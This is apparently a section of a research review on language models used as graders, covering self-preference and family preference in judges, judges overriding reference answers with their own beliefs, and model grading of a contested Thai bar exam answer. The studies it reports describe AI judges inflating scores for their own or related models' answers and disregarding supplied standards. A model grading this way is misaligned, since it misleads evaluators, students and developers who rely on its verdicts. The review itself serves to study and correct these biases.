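Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separate self-preference from both quality and leniency by counting only the criteria that an answer has failed. They take the share of its own failed criteria that a judge wrongly passes and divide it by the average share for unrelated models:

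self-preference ratio = share of own failures wrongly passed / share of unrelated models' failures wrongly passed

A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A judge that wrongly passes 40% of both is inaccurate but has a ratio of 1, because it does not favour itself. Other models from the judge's family do not count as unrelated. Pombal and colleagues calculate a separate ratio for them to measure family preference.

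Readers also need to know the two rates behind the ratio. Rates of 3% and 2% give the same ratio as 60% and 40%, but the judge with the higher rates makes 20 times as many of these errors.

### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues had 12 models from 2025 judge their own answers and each other's. In two of their three tests, a program could establish the correct verdicts. One of these, IFEval, checks whether a model follows instructions such as using no commas. Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two were statistically significant.

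In the other, LiveCodeBench, the judges had to say whether computer programs would pass a set of tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs failed, a ratio of about 20. GPT-5 was the best of the 12 judges at programming, so its mistakes were probably harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs into four groups by how often the judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and zero in the easiest one, so difficulty does not explain the whole effect.

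A model may also repeat its own misunderstanding when it grades, as with the Mayo Clinic's judge. This would raise the ratio even if the model had no tendency to favour its own answers.

### Medical answers

The third test used HealthBench's medical conversations and criteria. Six judges had ratios above 1, one had a ratio of 1.00 and five had ratios below 1. The table shows six of the 12 judges.

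| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 10.2% | 9.1% | 1.12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | .93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | .71 |

GPT-5 was a strict judge, as it was in Ren's comparison with physicians, but it had the highest self-preference ratio. In percentage points, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, favoured itself more than GPT-5 did (7.7 points against 2.9).

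These errors can change a ranking. After adjusting for how leniently each judge scores overall, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Self-preference explains only part of Gemma 3 4B's extra points, since four unrelated judges also overrated it by 3 to 5 points.

Self-preference was only slightly stronger on negative criteria (odds ratio 1.08), where a judge can overrate its own answer by overlooking a fault. The effect was larger in conversations about emergency referrals (2.2) and communication (6.5), although the second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from about 1.1 to 38.

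Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models, one from each family in the study, instead of physicians to decide which criteria the answers had failed. One of the five was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and if it shares GPT-5's biases, its vote makes GPT-5's errors look like correct verdicts. When they removed that vote, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 1.00 to 1.26. A bias common to all five models, such as one towards long answers, might not show up at all.

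The reference could also exaggerate GPT-5's self-preference. The same five models rated GPT-5's answers the best of the 12, so GPT-5 may sometimes have been right that an answer met a criterion when the majority disagreed. Its ratio was still 1.38 in a comparison with models of similar quality, but this too relied on the five models' verdicts. Physicians would have to grade the answers to show how often GPT-5 was wrong.

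Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models on 620 questions from practising American physicians. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. Because all eight models ranked the same answer, a strong model does not appear to favour itself merely because it writes good answers.

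On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. The effect appeared both with and without a rubric. It was smaller in 200 simulated consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

The measure compares a judge with other models rather than with physicians, and it cannot distinguish favouritism from a consistent difference in standards. For example, a model that ranks short answers highest may also write short answers and so rank its own first, though it might rank another model's short answer just as high. Its standard could even be defensible within an interpretive tradition, but the ranking would still favour that model, whatever the reason.

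In Afrasyab's smaller test with missing information, judges also tended to favour their own answers.

### Grading formats and panels of judges

Every judge in Ansari and colleagues' study favoured its own answers, perhaps partly because the judges saw all the answers side by side. Pombal and colleagues' judges instead checked one answer against one criterion at a time. When Pombal and colleagues compared formats on IFEval, using only open models, self-preference was much worse in pairwise comparison than with a rubric or an overall score, which produced similar amounts. They suggest that a judge can recognise its own answer more easily when it sees another model's answer next to it.

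In JudgmentBench, pairwise comparison separated stronger from weaker legal drafts better than rubrics did. A law firm that wants this advantage should use a judge from a model family that wrote neither draft, to reduce the risk that the judge favours its own answers.

Using a panel of judges can reduce the bias but does not remove it. A majority vote of five judges reduced GPT-5's ratio on code from about 20 to 4.2. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. The bias persists partly because the judges make some of the same mistakes. On criteria that every model's answer had failed, their verdicts agreed more than chance would predict (alpha was .31 on IFEval and .15 on code). Since the correct verdict was always "failed", this agreement must come from judges wrongly passing the same answers.

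A more capable judge does not reliably remove this bias either. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two strong models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other, out of 10. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer from such a pair, then subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that did not include its own answers. Stronger models were often no less biased, and some were more biased. Asking judges to compare the answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

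The pairs may not have been equal in quality. Three people sorted some of the answers into groups of equal quality, and their groupings matched the models' classification of pairs 79.8% of the time. The researchers had chosen difficult cases for this check.

Among older models, larger judges appear to favour their own answers less. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how often a judge chose its own answer with how often a panel of three other models chose it. The gap was 41.7 percentage points for a very small Qwen model and 2.1 for a much larger one. But much of the small model's apparent bias may have been incompetence. If a weak model's answers are nearly always worse, choosing at random will produce a gap of almost 50 points.

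Some judges also underrate their own answers. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that older models scored their own answers to general questions anywhere from 38% below the other judges' average (GPT-4o) to 90% above it.

### Family preference when no judge scores itself

Having one model judge another from the same family might avoid self-preference, but it does not avoid family preference. On HealthBench, GPT-5's family ratio was 1.37, so it also favoured gpt-oss-120b over unrelated models.

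*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured whether judges favour answers from their own model family, without having any judge score its own answers. It used four families of open models from 2024: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. A judge from each family compared every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 general prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts.

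Comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families would have been a misleading measure of bias, because some families' answers were better than others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of the available points and the other families' answers 46% on average, but part of that gap reflects the quality of Qwen's answers, which the other three judges scored at 54%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 50%, about the same as it gave the other families', but the other judges gave Yi's answers only 42%, which suggests that the Yi judge did favour its own family.

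Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' verdicts on the same family. By this measure, the family preference was 8.4 percentage points for Gemma, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 for Llama. Controlling for quality with human verdicts did not reduce the effect, although the two human graders agreed only moderately (kappa = .48).

The true preference may be larger than measured. When the answers swapped places, 55% of verdicts changed, and the researchers counted these as ties. This prevents a preference for the first answer from distorting the result, but it also hides any family preference in those pairs.

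The nearest evidence from literary work shows a smaller and less consistent effect. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges compared feedback that models had written on stories. Relative to the other judges, Gemma favoured its own family by 3.8 percentage points and Llama by 2.6, while Qwen disfavoured its own by 2.8.

### Do judges recognise their own work?

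One proposed cause of self-preference is that judges recognise their own text. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at identifying their own text also favoured it more. Pombal and colleagues tested this with nine open models by asking each judge whether it had written an answer. On code, the average self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own programs that they recognised and .72 for those they did not. On HealthBench, the figures were 1.01 and .78, so judges underrated the answers they failed to recognise but did not favour the ones they recognised. Even the code result does not prove that recognition causes the bias, since a judge might identify a program as its own because the program looks good.

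*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of authorship more directly by telling judges whose work they were judging. Ten models, most of them from 2026, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of characters, events, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times. The models wrote no text, so a judge could not recognise a model by its wording. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its selections 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

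The ten models then rated the unlabelled selections from 1 to 7. Seven rated their own higher on average, but much of the difference reflected the selections' quality. Kimi K2.6, for example, rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the rest, but nearly all the other judges rated them highly too. After controlling for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

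The researchers next paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and labelled each one, correctly or incorrectly, as the judge's own or another language model's. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored .43 points higher on average than those labelled as another model's. The true source made almost no difference (.02 points).

Six model judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their own work, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for other models' work. In a repeat with 90 research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

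These results show that what a judge is told about an answer's author can change its verdict. Evaluators should therefore avoid telling a judge that it is marking its own answer, as a system does when it asks a model to review its previous work. But the experiment does not show that judges recognise their own answers in blind grading, where the author is not identified.

Ansari and colleagues also gave judges the name of the model that had written each medical answer, and self-preference fell slightly, by .094 positions. They did not tell a judge which answer was its own. A model may not know the name its developer released it under, so the two results are compatible.

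### Familiar style and shared training

Judges may also favour familiar text without recognising it as their own. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words in a text. Wataoka and colleagues linked low perplexity to self-preference in 2024. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the average probability a judge assigned to words was about twice as high for answers from its own model family as for answers from other families. Controlling for this reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity caused this share of the bias, because something else could both make an answer predictable and lead the judge to favour it.

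Chen and colleagues changed the style directly by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same way. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the gap between its verdicts and the panel's from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The experiment shows that style matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of familiarity from that of recognition, since rewriting would also make it harder for a judge to recognise its own answer.

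Familiarity does not seem to fully explain self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found a self-preference ratio of 1.48 on code even among the quarter of answers that were most predictable to the judge. Chae and colleagues regard their blind result as further evidence against familiarity, because a model's own story ingredients should be familiar to it. That argument is weaker because their design removed the wording through which familiarity would normally work.

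Training can influence both how a model writes and which answers it favours. When Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same conversations, their self-preference gaps were 2.1 and 1.1 percentage points. The standard versions, which their developers had trained on different data, had gaps of 6.1 and 7.6. The shared training may have made the judges fairer, or just made the two models' answers more alike. Both models might still favour their common style over a third model's.

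It is hard to find an unrelated judge, because two models from different companies may be related through their training data. Pombal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which judges favoured models trained on text the judges had generated.

### Law, theology and literature

The direct evidence from a specialist field comes from medicine. There appears to be no comparable test in law or theology, so applying these results there assumes that model judges behave similarly when they grade legal or religious arguments. This is plausible, since style and shared errors could affect any written answer, but the size of the effect could be very different.

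Some results in earlier sections may reflect a judge's preference for models from its own family. In IslamicLegalBench, for example, OpenAI's o3 was the judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 came first. The judge agreed closely with two experts, which makes a large bias unlikely. Comparing o3's errors on GPT-5's answers with its errors on other models' answers would be a more direct check. But the experts graded only 140 answers, or about 16 per model if spread evenly across the nine models, so the result would be very uncertain.

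For literature, Tutone and colleagues' study of stories suggests that the model judge preferred machine-written text in general. Human readers rated the machine-written stories significantly higher than the human-written ones on only two of 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The model judge, which was not told who had written the stories, rated the machine-written ones higher on all 11. It also tended to give lower marks to stories that were harder for it to predict, which fits the familiarity explanation. The study does not show that the judge favoured its own stories over other models'.

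A model judge that prefers machine-written text could affect student grades even if it wrote none of the answers. Ansari and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which model judges favoured machine-written clinical answers over human ones, mainly because of their length and language. If this also happens with law or literature essays, a student who has a chatbot polish an essay could get a higher mark without improving the argument. Researchers could test this by having experts and model judges grade the same essays before and after a chatbot changes only the wording.

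## Does a judge follow a reference answer that it believes to be wrong?

Older models often don't follow a reference answer that contradicts a well-known fact. A model's "belief" here is the answer it gives when it has no reference. In the main experiment on this question, many judges marked answers wrong even though they clearly matched the reference, while GPT-5, the newest judge tested, almost always followed the reference. The experiment used short factual questions, so it is only indirect evidence about law, medicine and theology, where a judge may know a standard well without agreeing with it.

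### Swapping the reference

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses about 3,450 questions from four existing collections covering science, general knowledge, named people and things, and facts that change over time. The researchers replaced each correct reference with a wrong one in two ways. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. For a random swap, they took an answer of the same type from another question, for example changing the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. GPT-4o then wrote a sentence to match each reference, and the judges graded both sentences against both references.

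One question asks what Iceland is made up of. The original reference is "volcanoes" and the plausible swap is "glaciers".

| Reference the judge receives | Answer it grades | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | Iceland is made up of volcanoes | Correct |
| Volcanoes | Iceland is made up of glaciers | Incorrect |
| Glaciers | Iceland is made up of glaciers | Correct |
| Glaciers | Iceland is made up of volcanoes | Incorrect |

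The judge's task is only to say whether the answer agrees with the reference. Its accuracy with each reference is the share of right verdicts over the two pairings that use it, and the main measure is the difference:

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. A judge that ignores the reference and relies on its own accurate knowledge would score 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones. The table shows results for science questions with random swaps. The last two columns break down the accuracy with swapped references.

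| Judge | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, swapped | Matching answers passed | True answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
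| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |

(The last row's two components average 84.5%, slightly below the accuracy the paper reports.)

GPT-4o failed about 86% of all answers, whether or not they matched the swapped reference, as if an answer had to match the reference and also be true. Its score of 49.8% therefore doesn't appear to come from guessing. Lee and colleagues describe judges as disregarding the reference, which is only partly right here, because GPT-4o would have passed the true answers if it had disregarded the reference.

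The small reasoning version of Qwen made the opposite mistake. It passed 93% of the matching answers, but also 76% of the true answers that contradicted the reference, as if an answer only had to be true or match the reference. Its accuracy was close to the plain version's, but it would pass students who had ignored the lecturer's standard, while the plain version would fail students who had learned it.

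### Does a more capable judge follow the reference?

Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges still have this fault. Their results support this if capability means size. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the gap on the same science questions grew from 42 points for the smallest model to 49 for the next and 58 for the largest.

GPT-5's accuracy, however, never fell by more than 2.8 points on any of the four collections, with either kind of swap. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, released only four months earlier, fell by 41 points on science. These results make it hard to call the fault a fundamental limitation of model judges, at least on plain facts.

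Training models to reason before they answer may be part of the explanation. The larger Qwen-3's accuracy fell by 13.8 points in its reasoning version and 49.3 in its plain version. The gap was much narrower for the smaller Qwen-3, whose accuracy fell by 40.0 points with reasoning and 44.3 without. Two pairs of models are too few to show when reasoning helps.

The random swaps also exaggerate the problem compared with most real grading. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, one swapped answer is Bing Russell, an American actor. A human grader would suspect a clerical error and ask, but the judges could only return a verdict. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 22 points on science and by 8 to 13 points on the other collections, while GPT-5's fell by at most 1.3 points. These figures are a better guide for interpretive traditions, because a rival legal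 rule or religious ruling is rarely absurd.

### Is prior belief the cause?

To test whether belief explains the failures, Lee and colleagues picked questions that a judge answered differently from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. For example, the original reference for a word meaning the separation of church and state was "separationism", and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism". With these swaps, the gap on general knowledge questions nearly disappeared. The judges could evidently do the task when the new reference matched their own answers, so the failures did not come simply from misunderstanding the instructions.

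This control is less decisive than it looks. On these questions, the original reference contradicts the judge's belief. If judges always sided with their beliefs, they would do worse with the original reference than with the swapped one, and the gap would reverse. A gap near zero instead suggests that the judges treated both references alike. They may have held these beliefs weakly, or recognised the original answer as right once they saw it.

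How strongly the judge holds a belief may therefore matter more than whether it disagrees with the reference. Two other results fit this explanation. Gaps were larger when the swapped reference named a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it named an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

### Prompts that did not solve the problem

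Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. The table shows the gap in percentage points for two of the collections.

| Prompt | Science, random | Science, plausible | People and things, random | People and things, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples of swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
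| Reason step by step | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Step by step, majority of several attempts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference helped with random swaps but made little difference with plausible ones. Worked examples mostly made no difference or did harm. Step-by-step reasoning nearly closed the gap for plausible swaps about people and things, but made GPT-4o much worse at judging random swaps on science. The researchers read GPT-4o's explanations in 50 cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, it had overridden the reference with its own knowledge.

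No prompt eliminated the gap, but the wording greatly affected its size. With another widely used grading prompt, the gap for random swaps on science rose to 74.3 points. GPT-5 had a gap of 2.3 points with the standard prompt, so changing the model reduced the gap far more than any change of wording.

### Can a judge grade a question that it cannot answer?

Without a reference, a judge has to rely on its own knowledge. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge answers when they lack that knowledge. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all of them, and three people graded each answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the models, all from 2024, then judged the answers. The table shows each judge's kappa with the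 human consensus, separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and those it had answered incorrectly.

| Judge | No reference: judge had been right | No reference: judge had been wrong | Expert reference: judge had been right | Expert reference: judge had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .46 | .16 | .59 | .81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .61 | .13 | .73 | .69 |
| Phi-4 | .48 | .03 | .67 | .56 |
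| Qwen 2.5 7B | .31 | .08 | .54 | .56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | .23 | .18 | .43 | .65 |

Without a reference, every judge did poorly on questions it had got wrong. An expert reference largely solved this, and with one, the small Qwen model judged better than GPT-4o did without one. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) reports a similar result for a small model that had answered only 60% of a set of tricky factual questions correctly. When it used references to judge a larger model's answers to those questions, its agreement with human graders reached a kappa of .78.

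Other studies have compared whole models. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, with one right answer and one subtly wrong answer in each pair. GPT-4o wrote both answers, so a judge could not choose by recognising a better model's style. When GPT-4o judged the pairs itself, it did only slightly better than guessing. According to Nagl, the study shows that a model's accuracy as a judge tracks its accuracy in solving the problems.

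*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across 11 models, but a much weaker one from question to question. Most of the judges passed too many answers, so they were usually right about correct answers, whether or not they could have solved the question. Correct answers are also more common on easy questions, which the judge can usually solve, so its ability to solve a question seems to matter more than it does. When the study controlled for whether the graded answer was correct, the correlation between solving a question and judging it well was below .3 in 25 of 33 comparisons and never above .5. A model's exam results are therefore useful for choosing a judge, but they are a poor way to predict which of its verdicts will be wrong.

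Lin and colleagues also had each judge answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. This raised the correlation by about .35 on average, as expected, since a judge that grades against its own answer will tend to be right when that answer is right. Krumdick and colleagues found that the method can also make judging worse. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair, using its own answer as the reference raised its kappa from .78 to .86 on questions it could solve, but lowered it from .30 to .16 on those it could not. In an interpretive tradition, this method would make the judge's prior belief the grading standard.

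Statistical correction cannot fully make up for a weak judge either. Evaluators can have experts grade a sample of the answers, measure the judge's errors on it and use them to adjust the remaining scores. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can cut the number of expert grades needed by more than half.

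### When the reference is wrong

Judges that follow reference answers also follow wrong ones. Krumdick and colleagues had people edit the expert references so that they looked much the same but reached a wrong answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall kappa with the human graders was .69 with the correct references, .46 with no reference and .21 with the wrong ones. A judge that always followed the wrong references would have failed nearly every answer, giving a kappa of about 0, so these judges mostly followed them. In a few cases, a judge detected the mistake and rejected the reference.

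References taken from unrelated questions did not cause this harm (.50). This fits the difference between random and plausible swaps, since judges seem to defer much more readily to a believable reference than to an absurd one.

References can be believable but wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15 of the 40 model-written references that came with the maths and reasoning questions. A judge should therefore follow the reference but also report any apparent mistake in it.

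Even a correct reference can mislead a judge if it is only one of several good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a reference raised balanced accuracy from .645 to .919 on a task where it specified the only acceptable answer. On summaries, which people can write well in many ways, a reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, although under one of two scoring methods that increase could have been due to chance.

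### From facts to doctrine

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply beyond factual questions. The biggest difference in law or theology is that two conflicting standards can both be real. Suppose a student is asked whether a passer-by who sees a stranger drowning must help. In Germany, failing to give help that is necessary and reasonable is a crime, while English law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. If the question does not name a country, a judge that assumes English law may resist a German reference, much as GPT-4o resisted false ones. If the question says "under German law", a judge that knows German law has no reason to resist the reference, even if it thinks the English rule is better.

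Naming the tradition does not help when the judge is wrong about what the tradition holds. This kind of error is the closest match to the swapped-reference experiment, and it is probably common for smaller traditions. In the FiqhQA test of Islamic law, GPT-4o graded well despite often answering wrongly, so it must have accepted many references that differed from its own answers. The grading prompt left out the question, which may have made this easier because there was less to trigger GPT-4o's own answer. Leaving out the question might reduce such conflicts elsewhere, but the judge could then not interpret an answer such as "yes, in both cases".

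A judge can depart from a reference that it does not believe to be wrong, so a low rate of agreement does not show that belief is the problem. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had a model judge grade answers to questions about statutes against official answers. The judge failed 15% of the answers that human raters accepted and passed only 3% of those they rejected. This resembles GPT-4o's behaviour with swapped references, but one reason was that the judge failed answers that were consistent with the official answer but less specific. Similarly, GPT-4o more likely gave high marks for law in Karp and colleagues' Polish exam because it compared the judgments carelessly with the correct analysis than because it disagreed with that analysis.

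A harder case is a standard that the judge can state but that its training discourages it from endorsing. A seminary might ask students what a priest should tell a divorced Catholic who wants to remarry in church while the first marriage is still valid. The judge may be able to state the Church's answer correctly and still mark down a student who gives it, because it sounds unkind. GPT-5's good results with swapped facts do not show how it would handle such a conflict of values.

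Evaluators can also create the conflict by reusing a prompt written for factual questions. Under one prompt that Badshah and Sajjad tested, the judge must count an answer as false if it is true only "according to a belief system or tradition". That rule is sensible for astrological claims, such as that Libras are friendly, but a judge following it in a theology exam would have to reject correct statements of doctrine.

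A direct test for these fields would replace one real standard with another instead of using invented false ones. Researchers could have a judge grade the same answers against references from English and German law, or from the Hanafi and Shafi'i schools, with and without naming the tradition in the question. They should report wrongly failed and wrongly passed answers separately, since GPT-4o and the small reasoning Qwen had similar accuracy but made opposite kinds of error. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams with newer judges, includes a related check in which the judges also grade each case's own reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. This check can expose a judge that makes too little use of the reference, but not one that departs from it in favour of another country's rule.

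In medicine, standards also change. In 2000, American paediatricians advised parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergy until age three. Since 2017, US guidelines have recommended giving peanut to the infants at highest risk at four to six months. Judges followed swapped references more readily for facts that change quickly, which is mildly reassuring, but advice that has stood for decades may be as firmly fixed in a model as a fact that never changes. A judge that relies on what it learned in training will fail correct answers if the guideline has changed since, while one that relies on the reference will pass outdated answers if the hospital has forgotten to update it. The judge cannot always determine which has happened, so it should grade by the reference and flag the conflict for a clinician.

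## What does a judge do when the standard allows more than one reading?

In the most direct test so far, most model judges agreed with the majority of the examiners, and none consistently agreed with the dissenter. But the examiners disagreed on only one question, about Thai company law, and only one of them dissented. Other experiments suggest that model judges favor one side on questions that divide people, and that telling a judge how to interpret a rule changes its verdicts. The evidence that a judge's moral or political leanings affect its grades is much weaker.

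### Three examiners and 26 model judges

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared how examiners and language models graded a mock bar exam in Thailand. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote three questions on partnerships and companies. The examiners and 26 recent language models then each graded five candidates' answers to each question, 15 answers in all. Every grader had the question, a model answer, the candidate's answer and the Bar Council's grading regulation.

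Under the regulation, the mark depends on both the result and the reasoning. A correct result earns 0 to 1 point out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable, 2 to 5 if it is somewhat acceptable, 5 to 6 if acceptable, 7 to 8 if good and 9 to 10 if very good. The regulation has no rule for an answer that reaches the correct result but omits the decisive statute.

On the ten answers to two of the questions, the examiners agreed with each other as much as three leading models did, with an alpha of .75 for each group. On the five answers to the remaining question, alpha was .68 for the models and −.34 for the examiners, who agreed less than they would have by chance. Only three of those five answers were really contested, and leaving them out raises the examiners' alpha over the whole set from .36 to .73, close to the models' .79.

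### One contested answer

In the disputed question, a company's shareholders replaced its directors. The company registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it when two of the former directors ordered 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. Candidates had to say whether the seller could demand payment from the company. In a separate case, two of the new directors ordered refrigerators from another seller and the company refused them. Candidates had to say whether that seller could claim damages.

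The model answer is yes in both cases, and each answer is worth 5 points. The company must pay for the former directors' order because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code stops a company from using its directors' lack of authority against someone who dealt with them in good faith.

One candidate reached both results. On the former directors' order, the candidate reasoned that outsiders could not be presumed to know about the change before publication, and that buying refrigerators fell within the company's business. The candidate did not mention Section 1023/1.

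Examiner A gave the answer 1 point because it omitted the decisive provision and did not explain the good-faith exception. Examiner B gave it 7, finding that the reasoning supported the conclusions and that the provision was implicit. Examiner C gave it 8.

A's view has some merit. The seller wins because of the exception, not because refrigerators were part of the company's business, so the candidate may have reached the right result without knowing the rule behind it. In favour of B and C, the candidate did identify the fact that matters most to the exception, that the seller had no notice of the change.

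The strict reading is defensible, but A's application of it may not be, because the missing section does not fully explain a mark of 1. The regulation requires examiners to mark separate issues separately, and the new directors' order does not depend on Section 1023/1. An examiner who gave almost nothing for the former directors' order and a "good" mark for the new directors' order would give about 4 out of 10 in total. A gave no reason in the comment for going lower.

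A and the three leading models also credited the candidate with citing Section 1023, the general rule. But the printed translation of the answer cites only Section 66, on a company's purposes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### How the models marked the contested answers

The table shows the marks for the three contested answers. The answer described above is the first.

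| Grader | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

On these answers, 16 of the 26 models averaged within the majority's range of 6 to 8 points, four averaged slightly below it and two slightly above. Akarajaradwong and colleagues count any average of at least 5 as in or near that range, which includes all 22 of these models. Three others averaged between 4.5 and 4.8. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came close to A, and only on two of the three answers.

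A model can give marks close to the majority's for different reasons. GPT-5.4 Mini consistently commented that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete but the conclusion correct, and it gave high marks for the conclusion, whereas B and C had given credit for the reasoning itself. The three leading models took a position of their own on the first answer, calling the reasoning acceptable despite the missing section.

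### Why choosing a judge by panel agreement favours the majority

Benchmark designers often choose the judge whose marks come closest to the average of a human panel. The examiners' average marks for the three contested answers were 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8. A judge that gave exactly B's marks would be 1.6 points away from these averages, and one that gave exactly A's would be 3.7 points away. This method would therefore reject a judge that shared A's reading, however well it explained its marks.

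Compromise marks do even better. On the first answer, the leading models' marks of 5.5 and 6 were within a point of the average, although no examiner gave a mark between 1 and 7. Using the majority verdict instead of the average would favour B and C even more, as the alternative annotator test does when verdicts are labels.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) makes the general point that when several ratings can be correct, the way researchers collect and combine human ratings affects which judge they select. One remedy would be to ask each examiner for every mark they consider defensible, instead of a single mark. This would show whether the two sides are as far apart as their marks suggest. If B would also have accepted a 4, they are closer.

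### How much can three answers show?

The three contested answers come from the same question, so they are closer to one observation than to three. We also can't tell from only three examiners how common A's reading is among Thai examiners. If one examiner in three shares it, it would be surprising that none of the 26 models do. If only one in 20 does, about a quarter of randomly chosen groups of 26 examiners would include nobody who shares it. The models are also not independent, since they learned from much of the same text.

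A's reasons varied too. Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that the graders all saw the same facts and disagreed only about which category the answer belonged in. That fits the first answer. But A commented that the second answer ignores the difference between registering and publishing the change, while GPT-5.4 Pro credited it with citing that difference. Either at least one of them misread the answer, or they meant different things by addressing the difference.

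All the models used the same prompt, which required the mark before the explanation and did not require step-by-step reasoning. Nobody told them that people could disagree about how much a missing statute should count. The study therefore shows what these models do by default, and they might behave differently if they first had to set out both readings.

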